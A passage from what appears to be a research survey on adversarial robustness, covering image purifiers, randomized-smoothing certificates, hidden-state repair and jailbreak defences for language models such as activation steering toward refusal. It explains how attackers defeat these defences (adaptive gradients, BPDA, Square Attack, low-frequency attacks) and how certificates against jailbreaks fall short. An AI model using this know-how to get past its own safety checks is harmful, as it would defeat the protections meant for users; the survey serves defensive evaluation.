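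This is weaker evidence than the transfer results. The noise was random rather than adversarial, and all five comparisons used the same baseline. Even if the noise had no effect on a randomised purifier, the baseline would by chance be the highest or lowest of the six averages a third of the time, making all five shifts point the same way. Wang and colleagues ignored shifts of up to two brightness steps, which removes some of these false signals but perhaps not all.

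The finding casts doubt on the common description of purification as recovering the clean image. A purifier can still be useful without restoring the original, as long as the classifier then assigns the right label.

### Purifiers that optimise the image

DiffPure and GDMP send every image through a fixed sequence of denoising steps. Another group of purifiers instead searches for the most plausible original image, and its designers report that it withstands even the low-frequency attack.

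Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, introduced AAOpt. It starts from the received image x_a and repeatedly adjusts a candidate x to minimise

−log p(x) − λ · log q(x − x_a)

The density p comes from a diffusion model and is high for natural images. The density q comes from a second model, trained on perturbations from generated attacks, and is high when the difference between the candidate and received images resembles those perturbations. AAOpt therefore favors corrections that make the image more natural by removing something that resembles an attack. The weight λ balances the two terms.

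Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, replaced the single noise level in the diffusion term with several. The two-level version, TARO-2, adds heavy noise to the current image and denoises it to get a coarse estimate c, which should contain little of the attack. It does the same with light noise to get a fine estimate f, which keeps more detail. The image then moves a small step towards the target

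c + γ(f − c)

With the usual setting of γ = 1.4, the target lies beyond the fine estimate, f. If c gives a pixel the value 0.40 and f gives it 0.50, the target is 0.54. Overshooting restores details that heavy noise has blurred, but overshooting too far brings back the attack. In one comparison, robust accuracy fell from 87.04% at γ = 1.5 to 55.79% at γ = 3. A combined version, TARO-2-AA, adds AAOpt's model of perturbations.

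The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The PGD and AutoAttack columns use a budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD, one-step gradient approximation | AutoAttack, gradients through the full search | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAOpt | 91.53% | 85.12% | 85.54% | 85.41% |
| TARO-2 | 93.41% | 88.27% | 71.09% | not reported |
| TARO-2-AA | 92.61% | 86.91% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

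A version of DiffPure fell to 0% under the same low-frequency attack. If the scores of 85.41% and 90.10% held up, they would be the best evidence so far that a purifier can resist steering. They come from three trials of 64 images each. The attack lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy to only about 2.5 points below its clean accuracy. A drop this small could mean that the purifier is very robust or that the attack did not work.

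Attacks on these purifiers can easily go wrong. Each step of the search changes the image z to z − η∇L(z), where L is the quantity that the purifier minimises and η is the step size. The attacker needs the derivative of that step, which is

I − η∇²L(z)

where I is the identity matrix. As with GDMP's pull towards the received image, standard software omits the second-derivative term by default, which leaves only I. The attack then proceeds as if each step shifted every image by the same fixed amount. Wesego and Rooshenas explain this problem themselves. When they corrected it in tests of another group's purifier, CLIPure, robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0%.

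The paper's own main PGD test nevertheless used a one-step approximation to the gradient, and the paper does not specify which kind of gradient its low-frequency test used. Low-frequency images built against DiffPure left AAOpt with 93.2% accuracy and TARO-2-AA with 94.7%, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that the direct attack did find some useful information. Removing the part of TARO that deliberately blocks gradients also lowered its scores under PGD by less than two points. The paper does not report the usual check with a much larger budget.

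Plain TARO-2 gives the clearest reason for doubt. It scored 88.27% under PGD with approximate gradients, but 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the full search. The second test used a different attack and only 128 images, so better gradients may not explain the whole 17-point drop. But the drop is about four times the standard error of the lower score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

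The accuracy of AAOpt and TARO-2-AA did not fall in the fuller test, which counts in their favour, but that test was not stronger in every respect. Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack much less effective than PGD against DiffPure. For Score-Opt, an earlier purifier that also optimises the image, Wesego and Rooshenas list 64.96% under PGD and 74.22% under the fuller AutoAttack test, although the set-ups may have differed. A more demanding test would run PGD with many purifications and exact gradients through the whole search.

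The low-frequency results also omit plain TARO-2, the version most likely to be vulnerable. With the perturbation's overall length limited to 0.5, TARO-2 kept 69.21% and TARO-2-AA kept 88.19%. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that the plain version has more trouble correcting smoother, more widely spread distortions, and the low-frequency attack produces distortions of this kind.

The resistance of the other two purifiers may therefore depend on q, the model trained to recognise perturbations. An attacker who knows q could look for perturbations it does not recognise. The benefit of q also varies with the data. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, adding q lowered TARO-2's robust accuracy from 72.3% to 67.3%.

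The computation required is another obstacle to a convincing test. Wesego and Rooshenas used only 64 images for the low-frequency attack because each of its 100 steps required many runs of the purifier. PixelDefend was hard to test for the same reason years earlier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) described the heavy computation PixelDefend requires as "a form of obscurity", because a search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

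*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) groups purifiers that optimise their input with defences that adjust a model's parameters or activations while it runs. If someone repaired hidden states by a similar search, the robustness score would also mean little unless the attacker had gradients through that search.

No independent group appears to have published a re-test of AAOpt or TARO by early December 2026. The same two researchers designed both methods and produced all the scores in the table. The transfer study included neither purifier. The code for AAOpt is public, so others could run the missing tests.

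## What can be guaranteed by adding noise and denoising

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas attack tests give only an upper bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. A theorem guarantees that no change smaller than some radius can alter that label, whatever the attacker knows. Diffusion purifiers already add noise and remove it, so they fit this method well. But the guarantee covers only small changes, and a useful guarantee is much harder to obtain for prompts than for images.

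### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier. Its smoothed version returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the top label with a probability of at least p_A and any other label with a probability of at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image closer to x than

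R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The distance is the overall length of the change, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with p_A. When there are two classes, its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change δ. After the change, this classifier still gives the top label with probability

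Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, which lowers the top label's probability from 90% to 50%. Any smaller change leaves it above 50%. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because this worst-case classifier would be a counterexample.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be random and may include a badly flawed denoiser. It therefore partly addresses the fourth premise of purification. An attacker can still steer the purifier, but a change shorter than R cannot alter the most likely label.

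Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, their formula gives a radius of only about 3.8σ.

Labelling an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies per ImageNet picture, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could cause such refusals by pushing an image towards a tie, because the theorem rules out a change of label within the radius but not a refusal to answer.

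### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Smoothing works only if f can recognise very noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do this badly. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a publicly available diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier and retrained neither. Their method adds noise to the image, denoises it, classifies the result and repeats.

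The only adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. The noisy image in DiffPure's first step, √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, equals √α · (x + σz) when

σ² = (1 − α)/α

A large enough vote over DiffPure's outputs would therefore give a certificate too. At its usual setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9 and σ is about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 colour scale, so 100,000 copies could certify a radius of at most about 0.64. An attack that changes each colour value by at most 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74, so the certificate would not cover the attacks normally used to test DiffPure.

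Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step. The usual multi-step process produces sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and can introduce details that belong to another class. These errors may come more from the randomness than from the number of steps. In a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, an ordinary classifier recognised 35.8% of images after one-step denoising and 53.8% after 18 deterministic steps.

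Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) raised certified accuracy by searching for noise that the diffusion model removes badly, then retraining the classifier to label the resulting images correctly.

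The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second column shows how much each colour value would change, in steps of 1/255, if an attacker spread the whole radius evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Radius | Even change, in steps | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
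| 1.5 | 1.0 | 29% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

Each figure uses the best noise level for its radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in a column. Carlini and colleagues' system for radius 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 82.8% but cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any image. Their system for radius 3.0 has a clean accuracy of only 60.0%. The 2025 figures come from 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points.

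Purifiers such as GDMP and NADD need a different proof because they use the received image again during denoising, while the smoothing theorem requires f to depend on the image only through a noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) treats each guided step as a separate noisy measurement of the image and uses tools from differential privacy to limit how much the measurements reveal in total. With one form of guidance, this improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

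### Small radii and many samples

These guarantees cover much smaller changes than most attack tests allow. Brightening every colour value in an ImageNet picture by two steps out of 255 is a change of length 3.04, which is more than the largest radius in the table. A per-pixel budget of 4/255 allows a length of up to 6.1. Kassis and colleagues object that certificates don't cover changes that exceed the radius but remain imperceptible. Their low-frequency attack has no limit on length, so a certificate gives no general protection against it.

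Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 chip, so the 100,000 copies they used to certify one image would take about two minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.0% when changes to all colour values could total up to 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. However, real networks are not linear, so the certificates depend on how well the approximation holds.

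Another approach avoids sampling by building a network whose output can change only by a limited amount per unit of change in the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters, and treats even smoothing's small chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%, as unacceptable for security-critical uses.

### A certificate around a hidden state

The theorem applies to any list of continuous numbers, including a hidden state h. Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to h, repairs the result, lets the model answer and has a judge label the answer as a refusal or not. If the model refuses on 90% of noisy copies, it will also refuse more often than not when any hidden state within 1.28σ of h is put through the same process. This would be a guarantee against someone who could edit h directly.

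That radius may be tiny compared with the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 values, so the noise has length about 64σ. Even if the model still worked with noise as long as h, the certificate would cover movements of only 2% of that length. This percentage is even smaller for ImageNet images, but Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognisable under heavier noise, an advantage hidden states may not have.

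An attacker who writes prompts can make large changes to h. Replacing "prevent" with "cause" reverses a request, and a model that responds correctly to both versions must represent them differently. Added words also create hidden states at new token positions, which have no original state to measure from. A bound on the movement of a hidden state therefore does not bound the change to the prompt. Two differently worded prompts with the same meaning might produce states close enough for one certificate to cover both, but the defender would have to run both prompts to find out.

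The certified region may also contain no other prompt. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so the hidden states they produce are isolated points. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use this fact to prove, under mild assumptions, that adding a typical steering vector almost surely moves the model into a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. The proof doesn't rule out near matches, so it doesn't show how many prompts lie within a given radius. If no other prompt does, the certificate is correct but gives no protection against jailbreaks.

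*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) runs into the same difficulty. It bounds the probability that a movement of a given size in a hidden layer raises the model's expected loss by more than a set amount. Most small movements in that space correspond to some real input when the inputs are images, but for language the paper describes much of the space as "dead space" that matches no input.

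A defender would need a list of permitted edits, and proof that none of them moves h further than R, to turn a radius around h into a guarantee about prompts. Some certificates for text classifiers restrict the edits in this way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) adds noise in a latent space but certifies only against word substitutions from a fixed table. *Text-CRS* (2023) also covers reordering, insertion and deletion. It measures the distances between 65,713 words and their nearest neighbours in two embedding spaces to show what its radius means in practice. Someone writing a jailbreak has no reason to keep to such a table or to near-synonyms.

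### Certificates for prompts

A defender can also certify the prompt itself, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise does not apply to discrete text. Defenders usually hide or replace tokens at random instead.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, do this for a safety detector, a language model instructed to score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 1. In one version, they mask each token with probability β and average the detector's scores over many masked copies. In their attack tests, a text diffusion model fills in the masked tokens before the detector scores each copy, as a denoiser cleans an image before it is classified.

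Suppose a harmful prompt has an average score of p_A and an attacker replaces d of its tokens. With probability β^d, the mask hides all of those positions, and the detector cannot tell the altered prompt from the original. The worst case is that the attack succeeds on every other copy, so the new average is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, the bound is p_A − 0.99. It is useful only if the detector's average score on the original prompt is close to 1 and the threshold for flagging is barely above zero. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, roughly one flagged copy in 22,000. Even a perfect detector could then certify at most four replaced tokens, because the bound for five is 0.1⁵, which is below the threshold.

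On 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each, the best average certified radius was 2.02 tokens, using a GPT-4o detector and noise that replaces tokens at random instead of masking them. When Chen and colleagues recalculated a subset of their results with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero. They chose their original, lower threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on separate ones, so it is unclear how often the detector would flag ordinary users' requests. The certificate also covers only the detector's classification, not the answer the model would write.

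A much larger radius might not be desirable. For each request, Chen and colleagues judged the largest number of token changes that could not remove its harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12. With more changes, the request could become harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. A jailbreak that wraps the same request in a story can add hundreds of tokens and keep the meaning, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of what the guarantee should cover.

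Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, since success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper's replacement certificate assumes only that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and it uses two known attacks, GCG and PAIR, to estimate the decline. The resulting bound is more realistic, but a new attack that tolerates altered characters better could violate it.

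The original theorem applies more directly to models that accept pictures. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the picture and has a judge sort the model's answers into classes, which serve as the labels the theorem requires. This certifies the model against jailbreaks hidden in the picture, but only while the text of the prompt stays the same.

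## Purifying image features instead of pixels

Some image defences repair a network's internal features instead of the pixels, which makes them the closest image precedent for repairing language model activations. Their designers hoped that an attack's changes would be easier to detect in these features, which describe an image more compactly than pixels do.

### Why CLIP's embeddings looked promising

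CLIPure, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, protects CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns images and text into vectors called embeddings, and it is trained to make the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. To label an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings). CLIPure repairs the image's embedding just before this comparison.

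Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, supported this choice with a formula for "purification risk". They describe the attack as a random process that gradually changes a clean input and purification as a process that runs the other way. The risk is the KL divergence between the two, and their lower bound for it is

risk ≥ (σ²Δt/2) · E‖∇log p(x_adv)‖² − KL(p_adv ‖ p_clean)

Here σ is the noise level in the attack process and Δt is its duration. The first term is large when the probability of an input changes steeply around attacked examples. The second measures how far the distribution of attacked inputs is from the distribution of clean ones. The formula implies that a defender should work in a space where probability varies smoothly and attacked inputs differ clearly from clean ones.

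Zhang and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet pictures and estimated the second term in each space. It was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels. It was also larger for CLIP embeddings than for embeddings from a model trained only on images. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, repeats this theory and describes CLIPure as a "paradigm-level shift".

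But the proof contains a sign error. It expands the logarithm of a fraction with p_adv in the numerator and p_clean in the denominator. This should add KL(p_adv ‖ p_clean) to the risk, but the next line subtracts it. With the correct sign, the bound rises the further attacked inputs lie from clean ones, which reverses the argument for CLIP's embedding space. Even as printed, the formula is only a lower bound, so a small value would not show that the risk is small.

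Another weakness of the measurements is that the attacks targeted CLIP without the purifier. In one example, Zhang and colleagues observed that the attacked image had an abnormally high similarity to the wrong class. An attacker who expects a purifier does not need to push the embedding that close to the wrong class.

### The two variants and their reported scores

CLIPure works on the direction of the embedding and ignores its length:

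1. Split the embedding z into its length r and its direction u, a vector of length 1.
2. Estimate log p(z), which is high when the embedding is ordinary.
3. Take a step of size η in the direction that raises it, and rebuild the embedding:

   next u = u + η · ∂log p(z)/∂u, then z = r · u

4. Repeat for ten steps, normalising the direction each time, and compare the result with the class phrases.

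The normalisation in the first step matters because CLIP's cosine similarity depends only on angles. When Zhang and colleagues updated the embedding directly, they could hardly get robust accuracy on ImageNet above 10%.

The two variants estimate log p(z) differently. CLIPure-Diff uses part of the image generator DALL-E 2, a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings instead of pictures. It adds noise to the embedding, uses the model to predict that noise and treats a small prediction error as a sign that the embedding is ordinary. CLIPure-Cos uses the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of "a photo of a.", a phrase with no class name, so it needs no generative model. CLIPure-Cos takes 1.14 times as long as running CLIP alone, while CLIPure-Diff takes about 28 times as long and DiffPure more than 6,000 times.

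Zhang and colleagues reported that CLIPure-Cos raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 91.1%, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The earlier figure is for the best previous purifier in their comparison, which also lists 75.7% for a classifier built from a diffusion model. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they reported a rise from 59.6% to 72.6%. CLIPure-Diff scored 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on ImageNet. Undefended CLIP scored zero on both.

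### Two corrections

These scores came from the gradient fault already described for purifiers that optimise their input. When Wesego and Rooshenas corrected the attack code, CLIPure-Diff's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.0% to 0.0%, as did that of CLIPure-Cos.

Zhang and colleagues later added a correction to their paper, acknowledging that the original test was not a genuine adaptive attack and that a black-box attack could have exposed the problem. Another warning sign was that CLIPure-Diff's score on a dataset of car photographs rose from 65.9% to 66.3% when the attack budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. They had attributed this to the randomness of the diffusion model.

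The correction used Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores. It randomly changes square patches of an image and keeps the changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. With a budget of 8/255, CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.32%. Across 13 datasets, its accuracy averaged 3.56% under attack and 73.45% on clean images, compared with 3.61% and 73.48% for undefended CLIP.

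The geometry explains why the purifier made so little difference. The gradient of a cosine similarity is at right angles to the vector being changed, and CLIPure-Cos takes steps of size 30 from a vector of length 1. Suppose the embedding starts 80° from the blank phrase. The first step turns it about 88°, past the phrase to 8° on the other side. The second step turns it back about 77°. After ten steps it is about 58° from the phrase, on the side where it started.

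Every step also stays in the plane that contains the image's embedding z and the phrase's embedding b, so the result always has the form αz + βb. Its score for a class with embedding c is therefore proportional to

α(z · c) + β(b · c)

A blank phrase should be about equally similar to every class, so the second part hardly affects which class scores highest. After an even number of steps, α is positive, so the ranking of classes barely changes. Because the purifier rarely changes a label, it preserves clean accuracy but rarely corrects the labels of attacked images.

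CLIPure-Diff did much better against Square Attack, with an average accuracy of about 60% across the 13 datasets and 74.61% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues call it "exceedingly robust" in their summary, but they also report that its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA, compared with 94.6% under the same attack in the original experiments. The Square Attack result may also be too high, because CLIPure-Diff draws new noise on every run. Square Attack keeps or discards changes by comparing scores, and the noise can make a useless change look helpful or hide a useful one.

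The correction's comparison with other defences is also doubtful. It reports that two adversarially trained versions of CLIP kept less than 5% accuracy on average. But it lists their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95.51%, almost exactly that of ordinary CLIP, while the original experiments gave 77.7% and 79.6%, so the test probably used ordinary CLIP in place of both.

The 72.6% on ImageNet came from the same faulty code, and neither correction gives a new figure for it.

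### Stability as a defence

SODEF takes the features that an image classifier has extracted and passes them through a differential equation before the final layers assign a label. Qiyu Kang and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, train the equation so that features lie close to stable equilibria, points to which the system returns after a small push. An image's clean features and a slightly perturbed version of them should then end up at the same point.

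In one dimension, the equation dz/dt = −(z − c) has a stable equilibrium at c. After a time of 5, which SODEF uses, 0.7% of any initial displacement from c remains.

A classifier, however, needs different end points for different classes. For example, the equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. A feature that starts at 0.3 flows to 1. If an attacker moves the starting point to −0.1, the feature flows to −1 instead, so a change of 0.4 grows to 2. Stability suppresses changes that keep a feature on the same side of the boundary at zero, but magnifies changes that move it across. The designer must therefore also keep features far from the boundary, which is the original problem of robust classification.

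In the original tests, SODEF raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.69% to 57.76% under attacks with a budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim found that this gain depended on attacking with adjoint gradients, which had also made DiffPure look more robust than it was. When they backpropagated directly through the equation, the classifier scored 49.28% with SODEF, about four points lower than without it.

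An attacker can remove SODEF's robustness gain without using its gradients. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues built adversarial images against the plain classifier and then tested SODEF on them. SODEF's accuracy was 52.2% on 1,000 images, while the plain classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9%. The difference is too small to show that SODEF does harm, but these results show no benefit either.

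The original evaluation also included a transfer attack, but it had a flaw that is easy to repeat. When AutoAttack fails to fool the model it is attacking, it returns the original image. The plain classifier was fairly robust, so most of the images passed to SODEF were unaltered. Croce and colleagues got 60.9% when they transferred images this way. For the 52.2% result, they kept the altered image even when it had not fooled the plain classifier, because it might still fool the defended one.

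### Correcting every layer

Closed-loop control resembles activation repair most closely in its design. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treat a network as a system that moves through a sequence of states, one per layer, and add a correction at each of them. A follow-up, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022), writes the update as

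x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t + u_t)

Here x_t is the hidden state at layer t, F_t is the unchanged layer and u_t is the correction. The follow-up applies this to residual networks, image models whose layers add to a running state much as a language model's layers add to the residual stream.

The defence needs a model of ordinary states to choose the corrections. For each layer, Chen, Li and Zhang train a function E_t on clean data that compresses a hidden state to a few dimensions and then reconstructs it. A state that reconstructs badly lies away from the region that clean states occupy. For every new image, the defence searches for the set of corrections that minimises the sum over all layers of

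‖E_t(x_t) − x_t‖² + u_tᵀ R u_t

The second term, in which R is a fixed matrix, discourages large corrections. Optimising the corrections at all layers together accounts for how each one changes the states at later layers. Each round of the search runs the network forwards to compute the states, then backwards to find how to adjust the corrections.

In the simplest version, E_t projects the state onto the directions in which clean states vary most. If clean states vary only along the first of two coordinates, the defence moves (3, 0.5) back towards (3, 0). It leaves a state at (−1, 0) unchanged, even if an attacker moved that state there from (3, 0). Chen, Li and Zhang assume that the changes responsible for misclassification lie mainly outside the clean directions. This is the first premise of purification applied to hidden states, and an attacker who knows about the defence has a strong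 incentive to break it by making changes along the clean directions.

They tested on adversarial images made without taking the method into account, and reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of 50% with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 11% with the usual budget of 8/255. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections towards zero and because the gradients were too difficult to compute.

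Croce and colleagues rejected both reasons. An attack can succeed even when the defence makes large corrections, as long as the final label is wrong. The attacker can also avoid differentiating through the search by using a form of BPDA, which lets the search finish, treats the resulting corrections as constants and computes the gradient of the last forward pass.

Since no trained models were available, Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence with the linear version of E_t. The rebuilt version had 89.1% accuracy on clean images. On adversarial images made for the undefended network, its accuracy was 34.5%, below the reported 50%, while the undefended network's was 0%. The constant-correction attack reduced this 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger optimiser reduced it to 5.6%. The rebuilt version may have been somewhat weaker than the original, but it lost most of its apparent robustness to an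 attack that used only a rough approximation of the gradient. It also took 59 times as long to run as the undefended network.

The same re-test covered AID-purifier, a defence that uses a classifier's hidden states to guide changes to the pixels. It trains a detector on those activations to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, then adjusts each image until the detector labels it clean. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 56.0% on images attacked using the classifier alone. A direct attack on the classifier and purifier together reduced it to 43.8%, below the classifier's 49.3% without the purifier, so the purifier had made the system easier to attack.

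### Denoising the hidden states of text classifiers

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a closer precedent for language models in that it works with text, though it classifies text instead of generating it. It places a small diffusion model between a text classifier's encoder, such as BERT, and the final layer that chooses the label. The diffusion model is a single transformer layer, trained to predict the noise added to the hidden states of clean texts.

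To classify a text, the defence makes ten copies of its final hidden states and adds slightly different noise to each. It then applies five denoising steps, averages the copies and passes the average to the final layer. Only the small diffusion layer runs repeatedly, so this takes much less computation than running ten versions of a text through the whole model.

The main tests used attacks that replace words with similar ones or introduce small spelling changes. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT was 10.2% accurate under the TextFooler attack. An adversarially trained version was 54.7% accurate, and adding DiffuseDef raised this to 84.5%, while accuracy on unaltered text went from 95.0% to 94.8%. On film reviews the gain was similar, from 44.2% to 82.1%.

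These gains are large but have two possible explanations. The denoiser may bring the hidden states of altered texts closer to those of the originals, as Li, Zhou and colleagues report. It may also disrupt the search for an attack. TextFooler removes one word at a time and measures how the predicted probabilities change, then replaces the most influential words first. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that their averaged states make vulnerable words harder to find. The average successful attack on AG News needed 877 queries, up from 426.

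The first explanation is less straightforward here than for DiffPure. At the published settings, the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to each copy, which can hardly wash out an attack. Any cleaning must come mainly from the denoising steps, which subtract more noise than the defence added.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks, so their evaluation is broader than the one for closed-loop control. A stricter test would average each word's influence over many runs and optimise the replacements against the encoder, denoiser and classifier together. Without such a test, 84.5% is best read as accuracy against one word-replacement search.

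### Has moving the repair inside the network helped?

Purifying image features instead of pixels has made some repairs much faster but has not made them more robust to informed attackers. The table compares the first reported scores on CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores from later independent tests.

| Defence | What it repairs | Budget | Without the defence | First report | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
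| CLIPure-Cos | Final image embedding | 8/255 | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure-Diff | Final image embedding | 8/255 | 0.0% | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| SODEF | Features before the final layers | 8/255 | 53.69% | 57.76% | 49.28% |
| Closed-loop control | Hidden states at every layer | 2/255 | 0.0% | 50% | 5.6% |

DiffPure, which works on pixels, kept roughly 46% to 51% accuracy in its corrected tests at 8/255. CLIPure-Diff also uses a diffusion model but kept 0%, so the choice of generative model alone doesn't explain the difference.

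One likely reason is that a late repair acts after the network has amplified the attack. In the earlier one-dimensional example, purification could work only if the attack's shift was small compared with the distance between classes. Changes of a few brightness steps often meet that condition in pixel space. By the final embedding, a successful attack has moved the features across a class boundary, and a determined attacker can move them well into the wrong class's region. A purifier that receives only those features may have no evidence left that the image belonged to a different class.

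If this account is right, repairs at early layers should be more likely to work. Closed-loop control included early layers and still failed, but the re-tested version modeled clean states using only the directions in which they vary most. A better model of those states might help more, though it would make the search harder and the gradients easier to get wrong.

The results are more encouraging when attackers have no gradients and can only query the system. CLIPure-Diff and DiffuseDef both did well against such attacks. As with pixel purifiers, this protection depends on keeping the components secret, but CLIP is public.

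## Defences that move hidden states toward a safe region

A defence that repairs image features has to preserve what the picture shows, because the classifier still has to label it. A jailbreak defence can discard much of the prompt's content, because refusal is an acceptable answer to any harmful request and the model needs little of that content to refuse. Several designs therefore move suspicious hidden states toward those of harmful prompts that the model recognises and refuses. *MANATEE* (2026) instead moves them toward the states that harmless prompts produce. Designers call both regions "safe", although the model refuses in the first and answers in the second.

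### Shifting states toward refusal

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, push every prompt's hidden state in one direction:

1. Run the model on harmless and harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks among them, and record the last token's hidden state at chosen layers.
2. At each layer, find the direction d along which these states vary most, known as the first principal component.
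3. Build a mask m that keeps the 5% of d's components with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
4. For each new prompt, replace the last token's state h with

   h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying component by component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift changes about 205 of 4,096 components. A positive α moves the state toward the states of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and a negative α makes the model easier to jailbreak.

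Step 2 does not use the labels "harmless" and "harmful", so d separates the two groups only if the difference between them is the largest in the data. In plots for Llama-3.1-8B, the groups were mixed at layer 4 and separate in deeper layers, where jailbreaks lay between them.

Shen and colleagues argue that only a few components carry the safety information. At the same strength α, changing all the components made ordinary answers much worse than changing 5% of them, but the full vector also moves the hidden state further. Across a range of strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions performed almost equally well. Masking out the other 95% of components evidently loses little, but it may not gain much either.

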